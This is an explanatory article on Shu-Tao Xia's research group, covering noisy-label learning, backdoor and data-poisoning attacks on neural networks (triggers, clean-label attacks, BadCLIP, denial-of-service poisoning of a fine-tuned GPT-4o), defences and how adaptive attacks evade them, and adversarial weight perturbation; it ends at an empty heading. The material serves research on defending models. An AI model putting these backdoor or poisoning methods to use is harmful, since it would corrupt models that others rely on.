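# Shu-Tao Xia's research on backdoor attacks and adversarial robustness of deep networks

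## Shu-Tao Xia's career and the threats his group studies

Shu-Tao Xia (夏树涛) is a coding theorist and a professor at Tsinghua Shenzhen International Graduate School. He and various co-authors also study how people can attack deep neural networks and how to defend them. A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which it learns from examples during training. An attacker can interfere with the examples before training, the weights stored in a computer's memory, or the inputs the trained network receives. Xia and his co-authors have published work on all three, and on how owners can show that someone used their dataset or copied their model without permission.

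### From coding theory to wrong labels

Xia earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Nankai University in 1992 and a doctorate in information theory and coding there in January 1997, according to his staff page, Tsinghua University's *Shu-Tao Xia*. He spent the following academic year as a visiting scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. He joined Tsinghua's Shenzhen school in January 2004, became a professor in 2007, and now directs its Institute of Computer Science and Technology. In his early papers, many of them written with Fang-Wei Fu, he studied questions such as how often noise turns one valid codeword into another, an error the receiver can't detect.

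Coding has remained his main funded subject. Of the twelve projects that Tsinghua University lists him as leading, nine concern codes or computer networks. Two of these are on locally repairable codes, which let a storage system rebuild a lost block of data from a few others. Security accounts for many of his papers, but only one of the twelve projects, on protecting facial information on smart devices (2023–2025), has security in its title. The Chinese version of his Tsinghua page, *夏树涛*, lists his current interests as coding and compression, machine learning, computer vision and large models, and AI security, including jailbreaks of large models and the detection of generated text.

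The machine-learning papers on that list begin in 2016 with random forests. In 2018 the group moved much closer to security with two papers, both co-written with Yisen Wang and Xingjun Ma, on what happens to a network when part of its training data is wrong. Large datasets nearly always contain wrong labels, because crowd workers and search engines do much of the labelling, and a network trained for long enough will memorise them.

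Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*, tried to detect when a network starts memorising wrong labels. They tracked the "local intrinsic dimensionality" of the network's representation, which is roughly how fast the number of neighbouring examples grows as one moves away from a given example. This number falls while the network learns real regularities and rises again once it begins to fit wrong labels. When the rise begins, their method returns the network to its state one pass through the data earlier. It then trains on a blend of the given labels and the network's own predictions, giving the predictions more weight as training goes on. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 40% of the training labels wrong, the method reached 83.4% test accuracy, against 73.5% for ordinary training. The best rival method reached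 82.8%, so the gain over existing work was slight. It was much larger on a set of house-number photographs with 60% wrong labels (80.9% against 62.6%).

A wrong label can be corrected only if the dataset includes the right class. An image search for "jasmine" returns both the plant and a cartoon character, and a dataset of plants and cats has no correct label for the cartoon. *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for training on such data. Every ten passes through the data, the method flags examples that look like outliers within their own class. It then pushes their representations away from those of the clean examples and gives them less weight in training. When the researchers replaced 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images with house numbers and kept the old labels, the method reached 77.7% accuracy, and no competing method exceeded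 57%. In a related test, ignoring the labels of flagged images altogether lowered accuracy by about three points. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the detector wrongly flagging correctly labelled images near the border between classes. When 40% of the labels were wrong but the right class was in the dataset, the method did no better than the best existing one (78.2% against 78.7%).

The security papers came later, and Xia is usually listed last or near last on them. Yiming Li has been first author on much of the work on backdoors and dataset ownership, Dongxian Wu on adversarial training and perturbed weights, and Yang Bai on attacks through inputs and defences against them. Jiawang Bai led papers on flipping bits in stored weights, while Kuofeng Gao and Yinghua Gao worked mostly on backdoors. Bin Chen and Tao Dai appear repeatedly as co-authors, including on attacks against image retrieval.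 Searches in Chinese and English turned up no public statement by Xia on AI risk or governance, and the technical papers don't show his views on either.

### Backdoors and who can plant them

The label errors in the 2018 papers are accidental. Wrong labels scattered at random have little in common, so a network can only memorise them one by one. But if somebody chooses a few hundred images, puts the same small mark on each, and gives them all the same wrong label, the errors share a pattern that is easy to learn.

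That is the basic backdoor attack, which Gu and colleagues introduced under the name BadNets. The group's main account of it is *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Yiming Li, Yong Jiang, Zhifeng Li and Xia, posted in 2020 and published in the January 2024 issue of *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*. The survey illustrates the attack with handwritten digits. The attacker takes some of the training images, stamps a black square in the bottom right corner of each, and changes their labels to "0". The square is the trigger, the stamped images are the poisoned samples, and their share of the training set is the poisoning rate. The attacker then mixes the poisoned samples with the untouched images and releases the combined set. A victim who trains on it in the normal way gets a network that classifies ordinary digits correctly but classifies any digit with the square as a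 zero.

Two numbers measure how well a backdoor attack works. Benign accuracy is the network's accuracy on ordinary test images, and the attack success rate is the share of triggered test images for which it gives the attacker's label. A dangerous backdoor scores high on both. High benign accuracy hides it, since a user who tests the network on clean images sees nothing unusual. The trigger can also be a physical object or a feature that some pictures already have. Gu and colleagues used a post-it note on a traffic sign, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues later used features such as a car being green, so that nobody has to alter the test image.

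What an attacker can do depends on what the victim has handed over, and Li and colleagues distinguish three situations.

When a user downloads a dataset, the attacker controls only the data. The user still chooses the network and runs the training, and can clean the data beforehand and screen inputs afterward.

A user who rents a training platform supplies clean data, a network design and a training schedule. A dishonest operator can secretly change the data and the schedule, but not the network's structure, because the user would notice. The user can still repair the returned model, for instance by training it a little further on clean images.

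When a user adopts a finished model, the attacker has been able to manipulate the training data, the training process and the model itself. The user controls only how inputs reach the model, for example by preprocessing each image. The user can also repair the model if its files are available, but not if it is accessible only through a programming interface.

Li and colleagues observe that an attack that works through the dataset alone remains possible when the attacker controls more, and that a defence that needs little control remains usable when the defender has more. This is right about control, but a defence may also need clean data. Further training on clean images suits a platform's customer, who had a clean dataset to begin with, but someone who downloaded a dataset because they had none may have no images they can trust. The survey also concludes that later attacks, designed with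 the defences in mind, got past almost all practical defences.

### One formula for the attacker's aims

Li and colleagues describe the many variants of poisoning attack with a single objective. Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its true label, and $C(x)$ the class that the network with weights $w$ predicts for it. The attacker has a trigger $t$ and a procedure $G_t$ that adds it to an image, producing the altered image $x' = G_t(x)$. A rule $S$ maps each true label to the label the attacker wants the network to give. In the digit example $S(y)$ is always 0, but $S$ could instead shift every class to the next one. Let $d(x')$ be 1 if a person or a program can recognise $x'$ as malicious, and 0 otherwise.

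The objective combines three risks, each an average $\mathbb{E}$ over the relevant images. The indicator $\mathbb{I}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false.

- Standard risk, $R_s = \mathbb{E}\,\mathbb{I}\{C(x) \neq y\}$, is how often the network gets ordinary images wrong.
- Backdoor risk, $R_b = \mathbb{E}\,\mathbb{I}\{C(x') \neq S(y)\}$, is how often the trigger fails to produce the attacker's label.
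- Perceivable risk, $R_p = \mathbb{E}\,d(x')$, is how often somebody could spot the altered image.

All three are risks from the attacker's point of view, so the attacker wants them low. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the clean training set and $\mathcal{D}_s$ the part of it that the attacker poisons, the attack amounts to

$$\min_{t,\,w}\; R_s(\mathcal{D} - \mathcal{D}_s) + \lambda_1 R_b(\mathcal{D}_s) + \lambda_2 R_p(\mathcal{D}_s).$$

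The trigger $t$ comes from the set of triggers the attacker is willing to consider. The non-negative weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much it matters that the trigger works and that it stays hidden, respectively, relative to preserving normal behaviour. The poisoning rate is $|\mathcal{D}_s|/|\mathcal{D}|$.

BadNets is the case with one fixed trigger, $\lambda_2 = 0$ (the attacker makes no effort to hide the square) and $\lambda_1 = |\mathcal{D}_s|/|\mathcal{D} - \mathcal{D}_s|$. With 500 poisoned images out of 50,000, $\lambda_1$ is 500/49,500, or about 0.01. This choice of $\lambda_1$ makes the whole expression proportional to the average error over the poisoned training set, with every image weighted equally. Ordinary training reduces a smooth substitute for this average, such as cross-entropy, because an algorithm that follows gradients cannot work with a bare count of errors.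 In the download scenario, the attacker therefore doesn't have to solve the minimisation, because the victim does so by training the network.

Attacks with invisible triggers correspond to an infinite $\lambda_2$ and a detector that fires whenever the altered image differs from the original by more than a small amount $\epsilon$. (The survey reverses this inequality, apparently by mistake, since the reversed version would penalise precisely the triggers that nobody can see.) The perceivable risk does not account for labels, because the detector $d$ takes only the image as input. A person checking a dataset also sees the label, and a seven labelled "0" is suspicious however faint the trigger is. Li and colleagues make this point when they explain why some attackers turned to clean-label attacks, in which every altered example keeps its correct label.

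### Data poisoning and adversarial examples

Attackers can poison training data for purposes other than creating a backdoor. In what Li and colleagues call classical data poisoning, the attacker wants a model that does well on its training examples and poorly on new ones. A user can discover this by testing the model on a few clean images kept out of training, but a backdoored model passes this test. In the more advanced kind of data poisoning, the model behaves normally except on a few test images that the attacker picked beforehand, and those images carry no trigger. A backdoor can affect more images because the attacker can add the trigger to any image.

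The difference between a backdoor and this advanced kind of poisoning seems smaller than the survey's comparison suggests. Li and colleagues attribute both to a network's capacity to learn more than it should, and distinguish them by whether the attacker has to modify the test input. Yet the survey classifies the green-car attack as a backdoor, even though it requires no modification either. The remaining difference is that the poisoning targets a few chosen images, while the green-car attack targets every image that has a certain feature.

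An attacker can create adversarial examples without access to training. The attacker starts with a trained model and an image it classifies correctly, works out which small change to each pixel would most increase the model's error, applies it, and repeats. A change too slight for a person to notice is often enough to make the model misclassify the image. An attacker who cannot see inside the model can find such a change by querying it many times and observing how its outputs differ.

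Li and colleagues distinguish adversarial attacks from backdoors in three ways. First, a backdoor attacker needs some control over training, while an adversarial attacker needs repeated access to the finished model. Second, a backdoor attacker knows the trigger in advance and can use it at once, whereas an adversarial perturbation takes time to compute, which may rule out attacks on live systems. Third, they attribute adversarial examples to differences between how models and people behave, and backdoors to the excess learning capacity already mentioned. They offer no experiment to support this third distinction. The closest evidence they cite is a finding by Weng and colleagues that adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples so as to resist them, may increase the risk from backdoors. This suggests that the two weaknesses are not the same.

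The hardest case for this scheme, which Li and colleagues raise themselves, is the universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern computed once against a finished model that causes errors on many different images. The attacker prepares it beforehand and adds it to any image, just as with a trigger, so the difference in preparation no longer separates the two by the time of the attack. The method of design doesn't separate them either, because the survey has a whole category of triggers made by optimisation rather than by hand, and some of them are universal perturbations. Zhong and colleagues made triggers this way and kept them small enough to be invisible, and Zhao and colleagues did something similar in clean-label attacks on video classifiers. They reasoned that a network will easily learn a pattern as a trigger if it already pushes most images towards the target class.

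Access to training does still distinguish backdoor attacks from universal perturbations, as the survey's formula shows. The formula minimises over both the trigger $t$ and the weights $w$. If the weights are fixed at those of a model trained without poisoned samples, searching over $t$ alone is a search for a universal perturbation. A backdoor attacker also changes the weights, by altering the training data. The difference therefore lies in how the weakness arose, and measuring the attacked model alone may not reveal it, because the backdoor risk can be low in both cases. Revealing it would require testing the same pattern on a comparable model trained without the poisoned samples. A black square should have almost no effect on that model, while a universal perturbation made for it would still work. A trigger derived from a universal perturbation would probably fall somewhere in between,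 and the gap between the two models would show how much the poisoning added.

Backdoors and vulnerability to adversarial examples are still not independent. Li and colleagues cite a theoretical result that in federated learning, where many participants train one model together, backdoors are unavoidable under mild conditions if the model is vulnerable to adversarial examples. So if someone inspecting a model of unknown origin finds one pattern that makes it assign many images to the same wrong class, this shows that the model is unsafe to use where others can tamper with its inputs, but not that anyone tampered with its training.

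## Backdoors planted through training data, and defences against them

A BadNets attacker picks a trigger before training and has to reproduce it later, on an image that somebody else may have resized, cropped or photographed. If the backdoor responds only to a near-perfect copy of the trigger, a user can stop it from activating by altering every image slightly before classifying it.

### Moving a trigger by three pixels

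In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) tested how closely the trigger in a test image must match the one used in training. They trained two standard image classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. A quarter of the training images carried the trigger, a 3×3 black-and-grey square in the bottom right corner. The attack always succeeded when the square was in the same place at test time. Moving it two or three pixels cut the success rate below 50%. Darkening its grey pixels also weakened the attack sharply, but brightening them made no difference.

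The set-up probably makes this backdoor look more fragile than many real ones would be. The researchers randomly padded and cropped the training images, a routine way to add variety, before stamping the trigger, so the square sat on the same pixels in every poisoned image. Someone who downloads a poisoned dataset would crop the images after the attacker had stamped them, which would shift the square and probably teach the network to recognise it in several positions.

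Because a user doesn't know where the trigger is, the defence transforms the whole image. Li and colleagues tried flipping the image left to right and a method they call ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image by a few pixels and pads it back to full size with a randomly placed black border. On VGG-19, a four-pixel ShrinkPad cut the success of BadNets from 100% to 1.6%, but benign accuracy fell from 91.9% to 87.6%, a large loss for a user who may not be under attack. Flipping cut success to 1.1% and lowered benign accuracy by less than one point.

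But flipping did not weaken a clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues, which succeeded 95.7% of the time with the flip and 95.6% without it. The trigger in that attack is symmetrical, so its mirror image is the same pattern in the same place. ShrinkPad does move the trigger, and it cut the success rate to 3.7%, though shrinking the image by only two pixels left it at 67.1%.

An attacker can prepare for all of this by transforming the poisoned images too. Let $\theta$ stand for a random choice of flip and shrinkage, $\mathcal{D}_p^{\theta}$ for the poisoned images after that transformation, $\mathcal{D}_b$ for the clean images and $\mathcal{L}$ for the training loss. The enhanced attack then trains the network to solve

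$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\in\,\mathcal{D}_p^{\theta}\,\cup\,\mathcal{D}_b}\; \mathcal{L}\big(C(x;w),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Averaging over every possible transformation would take too long, so the researchers drew one at random for each poisoned image. With this enhancement, BadNets succeeded 100% of the time on both networks, whether the user flipped the image, shrank it or left it alone. When testing against the defences, the researchers also transformed the clean training images to make sure the black border had not become the trigger. The clean-label attack gained less from the enhancement. On VGG-19 it succeeded 90.9% of the time against the four-pixel ShrinkPad, but its success rate on unaltered images fell from 95.6% to 86.0%, which the researchers attribute partly to its use of fewer poisoned images.

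A camera also transforms images, since its distance and angle change the trigger's position and size. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) tested this with printed CIFAR-10 images that carried the trigger, photographed from near and far. The network with the enhanced backdoor assigned every photograph to the attacker's class, while the one with the ordinary backdoor did not. The paper gives no success rate and the test covers only a few pictures, so it shows that the attack can work through a camera but not how often.

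### What counts as a trigger in other tasks

In image classification, the attacker ties a trigger to a label. Some tasks offer no such label.

A speaker verification system is trained on one set of voices but must recognise customers who enrol later, whom the attacker has never heard. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification*, therefore grouped the training speakers by how similar they sound and gave each group its own quiet tone as a trigger. At test time the attacker plays all the tones in turn, hoping that the customer resembles one of the groups. Using a single tone for all speakers failed in three of four tests, and in the fourth it worked only by badly damaging the system's ordinary accuracy. The grouped attack is counted as successful against a customer if the system accepts any of 20 tones. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*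 (2025) objects that such attacks can need up to 25 verification attempts, which a real system would seldom allow. Limiting failed attempts would probably make this attack much less effective.

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so an attacker can make a model mislabel one kind of object without affecting the rest of the scene. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Semantic Segmentation Models*, relabelled people as palm trees in the poisoned images. Their trigger was either a black line or a wall already in the scene. The wall worked less well but required no change to the image. The attack is far from perfect, but *ConSeg* (2025) warns that the weakness of earlier segmentation attacks has created a false sense of security, and it presents a stronger attack.

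*Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor that makes a visual tracker lose the object it is following, which a user has marked in the first frame of a video. Li, Zhong and colleagues first tried reversing the labels that tell the tracker which regions contain the object, but this barely worked on the tracker SiamFC++. They then alternated ordinary training with steps that push the network's internal representation of a frame as far as possible from that of the same frame with the trigger. Because the tracker keeps using the first frame as its template, a trigger in that frame is enough to make tracking fail for the rest of the video. After further training on clean data, precision was still more than 40 points lower on attacked videos than on clean ones. The backdoor was less well hidden in another tracker, SiamRPN++, whose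 score on ordinary videos fell from 63.2 to 55.7.

Random transformations can also defeat a trigger in point clouds, which represent a shape as a set of points in space. In *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2022) used a 10° rotation as the trigger and varied how far the victim rotated objects at random during training. The attack succeeded 97.5% of the time with rotations of up to 10°, 11.7% with rotations of up to 20°, and 3.4% with rotations of any angle. Random rotation gives ordinary objects the trigger too, whereas a square patch survives random shifts because ordinary images never contain it. The researchers replaced the rotation with a smooth deformation that bends each region of the shape slightly differently, which routine processing is unlikely to reproduce.

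CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classifies an image by comparing it with a short description, or prompt, for each class. Users with few images can adapt it by learning better prompts and leaving its weights alone. Bai, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *BadCLIP*, consider a dishonest provider of this service. The provider trains a small network that writes the prompts after seeing the image, together with a faint noise pattern $\delta$ as the trigger. With $t$ as the target class and $\tilde p$ as the model's predicted probability, the training minimises

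$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \tilde p(t \mid x+\delta)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \tilde p(y \mid x)\big], \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

This is the survey's general objective with equal weight on the backdoor and normal behaviour, and a hard limit on the trigger's visibility. The trigger changes both the image's representation and the text that CLIP compares it with. Average benign accuracy stayed within two percentage points of a comparable method without a backdoor, but on unseen classes of pets it fell from 97.7% to 84.0%, which a careful customer might notice.

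| Task | Paper | What the attacker controls | Trigger | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker verification | Zhai and colleagues | Training data | A quiet tone for each group of speakers | 45–63.5% success |
| Semantic segmentation | Li and colleagues | Training data | A black line, or a wall in the scene | 78–83% success with the line, 72–76% with the wall |
| Visual tracking | Li and colleagues | The whole training process | A small square in the first frame | Overlap score of SiamFC++ falls from 62.7 to 18.8 |
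| 3D point clouds | Gao and colleagues | Training data | A smooth deformation | 73–99% success after outlier removal and rotation, 47.5% after all seven processing steps |
| Image recognition with CLIP | Bai and colleagues | Prompt learning, with 16 images per class | Faint noise | 99.5% success on seen classes, 99.0% on unseen ones |

The group has also studied less conspicuous ways to poison a dataset. Clean-label attacks tend to be weak, and *Not All Samples Are Born Equal* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2023) strengthens them by poisoning images that are hard for a network to learn rather than random ones. *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger* (2023) limits both how many pixels a trigger changes and how much it changes them. Poisoning can also raise a system's running costs. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024)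 fine-tuned GPT-4o on data containing a single poisoned example, which made the model generate text up to its maximum length.

### Taking away the lock, the key or the fit

In their survey, Li and colleagues compare a backdoor to a lock and its trigger to the key. An attack works only if the model contains a backdoor, the input contains a trigger and the two match, so a defender can stop it by preventing any one of these.

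ShrinkPad processes an input so that any trigger in it no longer matches the backdoor in the model. Defenders can also screen inputs for triggers as they arrive. One method overlays other pictures on an input and checks whether the prediction stays the same, because a trigger tends to force its label whatever else the image contains. To prevent or remove the backdoor itself, defenders can filter the training data, change how the network trains, or repair the trained model, for instance by pruning neurons that stay inactive on clean images. The survey finds that defences usually require a lot of computation, except for methods such as ShrinkPad that only process the input.

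In *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) try to prevent the network from learning to link the trigger to the attacker's class. Their method splits the training set into a trusted pool and a suspect pool. The network trains normally on the trusted pool but uses only the images, not the labels, from the suspect pool. A poisoned image in the suspect pool can still help the network learn what images look like, but it no longer ties the trigger to the attacker's class.

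The method sorts the data in three stages, repeating the sorting after every pass through the data. The trusted pool starts with ten images per class that the defender knows to be clean. For the first 60 passes on CIFAR-10, it grows by ten more per class every five passes. The method adds the images on which the network's loss (its error on the given label) is lowest, because a network that has learned mainly from clean images should have a high loss on a triggered image with a false label.

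From pass 60 to pass 90, the trusted pool takes in the half of the whole dataset with the lowest loss, regardless of class. Keeping a fixed quota for each class could force some poisoned images into the pool, because the quota would also apply to the attacker's target class, which contains them.

Some clean images are still difficult to separate from poisoned ones because they are hard to learn and have equally high losses. To tell them apart, the method copies the network and trains the copy for one pass on the entire dataset, with all its labels. A trigger is easy to learn, so the loss on poisoned images drops quickly, while the loss on hard clean images barely changes. The method adds the images with the smallest drop to the trusted pool and discards the copy. Without this last stage, accuracy reached only about 80%.

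On CIFAR-10, the defence cut the average success rate of six attacks from 99.4% to 1.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 94.2% to 93.3%. Results on traffic signs and a subset of ImageNet were at least as good. Training took 9,990 seconds, compared with 45,850 for DBD, an earlier defence that also divides the data into two pools. ABL took 3,200 seconds but needs separate tuning for each attack.

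Its weakness is that it relies on an initial set of 100 clean images. The defence still worked when three of them were poisoned, but when four were poisoned, two of the four attacks tested succeeded about 99% of the time. A defender who downloaded the dataset and has no trusted images from it can use 100 from ImageNet instead. In a test of this substitution, accuracy stayed above 92% and attack success stayed below 4%.

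The group has also studied defences based on the network's structure and on adversarial training. Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) found that backdoors depend heavily on the connections that let signals skip layers, so *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts* weakens some of them. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that the effect of adversarial training on backdoors depends on which changes the network is trained to resist. Training on spatially distorted images gave notable protection against patch triggers. This qualifies the finding by Weng and colleagues that adversarial training may increase the risk from backdoors.

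### Do almost all defences fail?

The survey concludes that adaptive attacks get past almost all empirical defences, which rest on observation and offer no proof. It cites two papers for this general claim, along with a study in which Tang and colleagues defeated several methods of filtering training data.

The group's own experiments give it some support. In the paper that introduced ShrinkPad, the defence failed against the enhanced attack. DBD failed even against attacks that were not adapted to it. In tests by Gao and colleagues, two attacks older than DBD still succeeded against it, one 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 and the other 99.9% of the time on traffic signs. Gao and colleagues designed a competing method, but they plausibly attribute these failures to DBD briefly training its final layer on every label in the poisoned dataset.

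Their own defence may be an exception. They designed two adaptive attacks against it. In one, the attacker shapes the trigger so that the loss on poisoned images falls no faster than on clean ones, which should confuse the last stage of sorting. This attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against an undefended network and 1.4% of the time against the defence. Gao and colleagues suggest that the trigger failed because the attacker had to design it on a different, clean network. A better way of transferring the trigger might therefore succeed, and the designers of a defence have little reason to search for one as hard as an opponent would.

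In the point-cloud study by Gao and colleagues, a victim who knew about the deformation applied random versions of it during training. The attack still succeeded at least 55% of the time because the victim did not know the exact settings.

BackdoorBench, by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), tested eight attacks against nine defences under the same conditions. Its lead author, Baoyuan Wu, wrote the trigger, speaker and point-cloud papers with Xia, so it is not fully independent of Xia's group. The group's own toolbox for such comparisons, BackdoorBox (Li, Ya and colleagues, 2023), collects attacks and defences in one place. Testing a defence against existing attacks can expose a failure, but a good score doesn't show that the defence would survive an attack designed to beat it.

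The same caution applies to newer defences from the group. *Neural Antidote* (2025) repairs a backdoored CLIP model by learning new prompts, the component that BadCLIP corrupts, and reports an average attack success rate below 1% across seven attacks. *Coward* (2025), a defence for federated learning, relies on the observation that planting a new backdoor tends to weaken an earlier one. The server plants a harmless mark and flags as suspicious any participant whose update erases it.

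The verdict therefore looks sound for defences that depend on one fixed property of known triggers, such as their position. There is less evidence for or against it for defences that change the training itself. Certified defences instead come with a proof that no trigger below a certain size can change a prediction, typically obtained by adding random noise and combining many noisy results. Li and colleagues note that the proofs rest on assumptions that seldom hold in practice, and that these defences usually perform worse than empirical ones.

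The survey's five open directions are effective and efficient defences, better trigger design, semantic and physical attacks, tasks beyond image classification, and the mechanism by which a backdoor forms and fires. The group has done most on new tasks and least on the mechanism. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* gives an early clue to the mechanism by mapping the pixels that most affect a network's output. On a triggered image, these pixels lay mainly on the trigger. When the researchers transformed the image, the pixels moved back to the object in a network with an ordinary backdoor, but stayed on the trigger in one with the enhanced backdoor. The maps show what the network responds to, but don't explain why a small share of the training data is enough to create that response.

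## Small changes to inputs and to stored weights

An attacker can exploit a trained network without altering its training data, by slightly changing its input images or, with access to the computer running it, its stored weights. Defenders also use both kinds of change. Xia helped develop a form of adversarial training that slightly changes the weights as well as the images.

### Training on the worst nearby image

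Adversarial training replaces each training image with a nearby image on which the network does as badly as possible. For $n$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, a network $f_w$ with weights $w$, and a loss $\ell$, it solves

$$\min_{w}\;\rho(w),\qquad \rho(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\ell\big(f_w(x_i'),\,y_i\big).$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the altered image $x_i'$ that raises the loss most without changing any pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on these altered images. Solving the inner problem exactly is impractical, so training usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in several small steps that increase the loss and brings it back within the limit after each step. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight levels on the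 0–255 scale of pixel values.

Networks trained this way overfit badly. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data. Its robust accuracy reached 84% on the training images but only 43% on the test images. In ordinary training, the gap between training and test accuracy stays below ten points. Robust accuracy on the test images peaked at pass 103 and then declined, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising.

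Wu, Xia and Wang tried to explain the gap between robustness on training and test images by measuring how the loss changes when the weights move. If the loss barely changes, the network is in a flat region, and if it climbs steeply, the region is sharp. The best weights for the training images are never quite the best for the test images, so a network in a flat region should lose less robustness on new images. In their experiments, the region became sharper as the gap widened. Earlier researchers had missed this link because they tested each network with shifted weights on adversarial examples made for the original network, which understated the loss. Wu, Xia and Wang made new examples for each shift.

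### Perturbing the weights as well

Their method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), trains the network to do well even after the worst small shift $v$ in its weights. If $w_l$ and $v_l$ are the weights and the shift in layer $l$, the objective is

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{v}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i'),\,y_i\big),\qquad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\,\|w_l\|\ \text{ for every layer } l.$$

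For each small batch of images, the algorithm does the following:

1. It holds the weights fixed and runs ten steps of PGD on the images.
2. It holds the resulting images fixed and shifts the weights in the direction that most raises the average loss on the batch. No layer moves by more than a fraction $\gamma$ of its norm, a measure of the overall size of its weights.
3. It computes the gradient at the shifted weights, removes the shift, and updates the original weights: $w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla\rho(w+v)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the batch stands in for the full training set.

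The limit is relative because weights have no natural scale. In a network whose activations keep positive numbers and set negative ones to zero, multiplying one layer by ten and dividing the next by ten leaves every prediction unchanged. A fixed limit would allow different relative changes in these two equivalent networks.

The direction of the shift matters a lot. The main experiments used a $\gamma$ of 0.005, or half a percent of each layer's norm. Random shifts had to be about 60% of the norm to flatten the region, and that made the network hard to train.

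Wu, Xia and Wang added AWP to five existing training methods and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard combination of three attacks that use the model's gradients and one that only queries the model. In the table, TRADES balances benign accuracy against robust accuracy, MART puts extra weight on misclassified images, and RST uses additional unlabelled images.

| Training method (CIFAR-10, limit 8/255) | Benign accuracy, without and with AWP | Robust accuracy, without and with AWP |
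|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.07%, 85.57% | 52.60%, 54.04% |
| TRADES | 84.65%, 85.36% | 53.08%, 56.17% |
| MART | 84.17%, 84.43% | 51.10%, 54.23% |
| Pre-training on other data | 87.89%, 88.33% | 54.92%, 57.39% |
| RST | 89.69%, 88.25% | 59.53%, 60.05% |

Robust accuracy rises by half a point to three points, and training takes about 8% longer. Each robust score is the highest that any saved version of the network reached on the test images, which inflates all the scores.

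AWP's benefit looks much larger without early stopping. On the smaller ResNet-18, under the PGD attack, AWP raised robust accuracy at the end of training from 44.4% to 54.7%. At each method's best point, robust accuracy was 52.8% without AWP and only slightly higher, 55.4%, with it.

### How much flatness explains

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) found the same pattern in an independent comparison, *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, which tested many variants of adversarial training with AutoAttack. AWP raised robust accuracy from 37.2% to 45.7% without early stopping, but only from 45.4% to 46.4% with it, a difference of ten images out of 1,000. AutoAugment, a routine way of varying the training images, did about as well as AWP in both cases. Much of AWP's benefit therefore seems to come from preventing overfitting, which methods that need less computation can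 also do.

Stutz and colleagues also measured flatness directly, whereas Wu, Xia and Wang had judged it from plots. They computed how much the loss on adversarial examples rises after random shifts in the weights (average-case flatness) and after the most harmful shift (worst-case flatness). Across their models, the loss on adversarial examples correlated at 0.85 with average-case flatness but only 0.54 with worst-case flatness, which AWP optimises. AWP improved worst-case flatness considerably over standard adversarial training, but AutoAugment, which does not optimise for it, improved it more.

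Stutz and colleagues caution that the worst-case measure depends heavily on the size of the shift, which makes it less reliable for comparing methods. Their result still fits the theory in the AWP paper fairly well. The bound in that paper contains the average rise in loss over random shifts. Wu, Xia and Wang replace this average with the worst case because a maximum is never smaller than an average. AWP is therefore a safe substitute for what the bound requires, but possibly not the closest one.

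Flatness alone is also not enough. In the experiments by Wu, Xia and Wang, early stopping gave the flattest region and the smallest gap of the methods compared, but not the highest robust accuracy on test images. Training had stopped when robust accuracy on the training images was only about 60%.

Very large weight shifts can prevent a network from learning. Wu, Bojchevski and Huang (2022), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Improves Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, found that such shifts make the network's outputs so extreme that the gradient almost vanishes. On a simple two-class problem, a shift 2.5 times the norm of each layer reduced accuracy from 97% to chance. That is 500 times the relative size used in the main CIFAR-10 experiments, so the problem matters mostly to people who want to use much larger shifts. The paper's remedy is to leave the weights of the last layers unshifted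 and mix in the ordinary loss.

In 2020, models trained with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) ranked first on the AutoAttack leaderboard for CIFAR-10, both with and without additional training data. Leading models on later leaderboards rely heavily on other techniques. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used nine models from RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard. The best had a robust accuracy of 59.56% at a limit of 4/255, which is not comparable with the CIFAR-10 scores because both the images and the limit differ. That model's developers combined adversarial training with extensive pre-training, heavy data augmentation and weight averaging. The descriptions of the nine defences do not mention AWP, although weight averaging is also known to lead to flatter regions.

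### Suppressing channels

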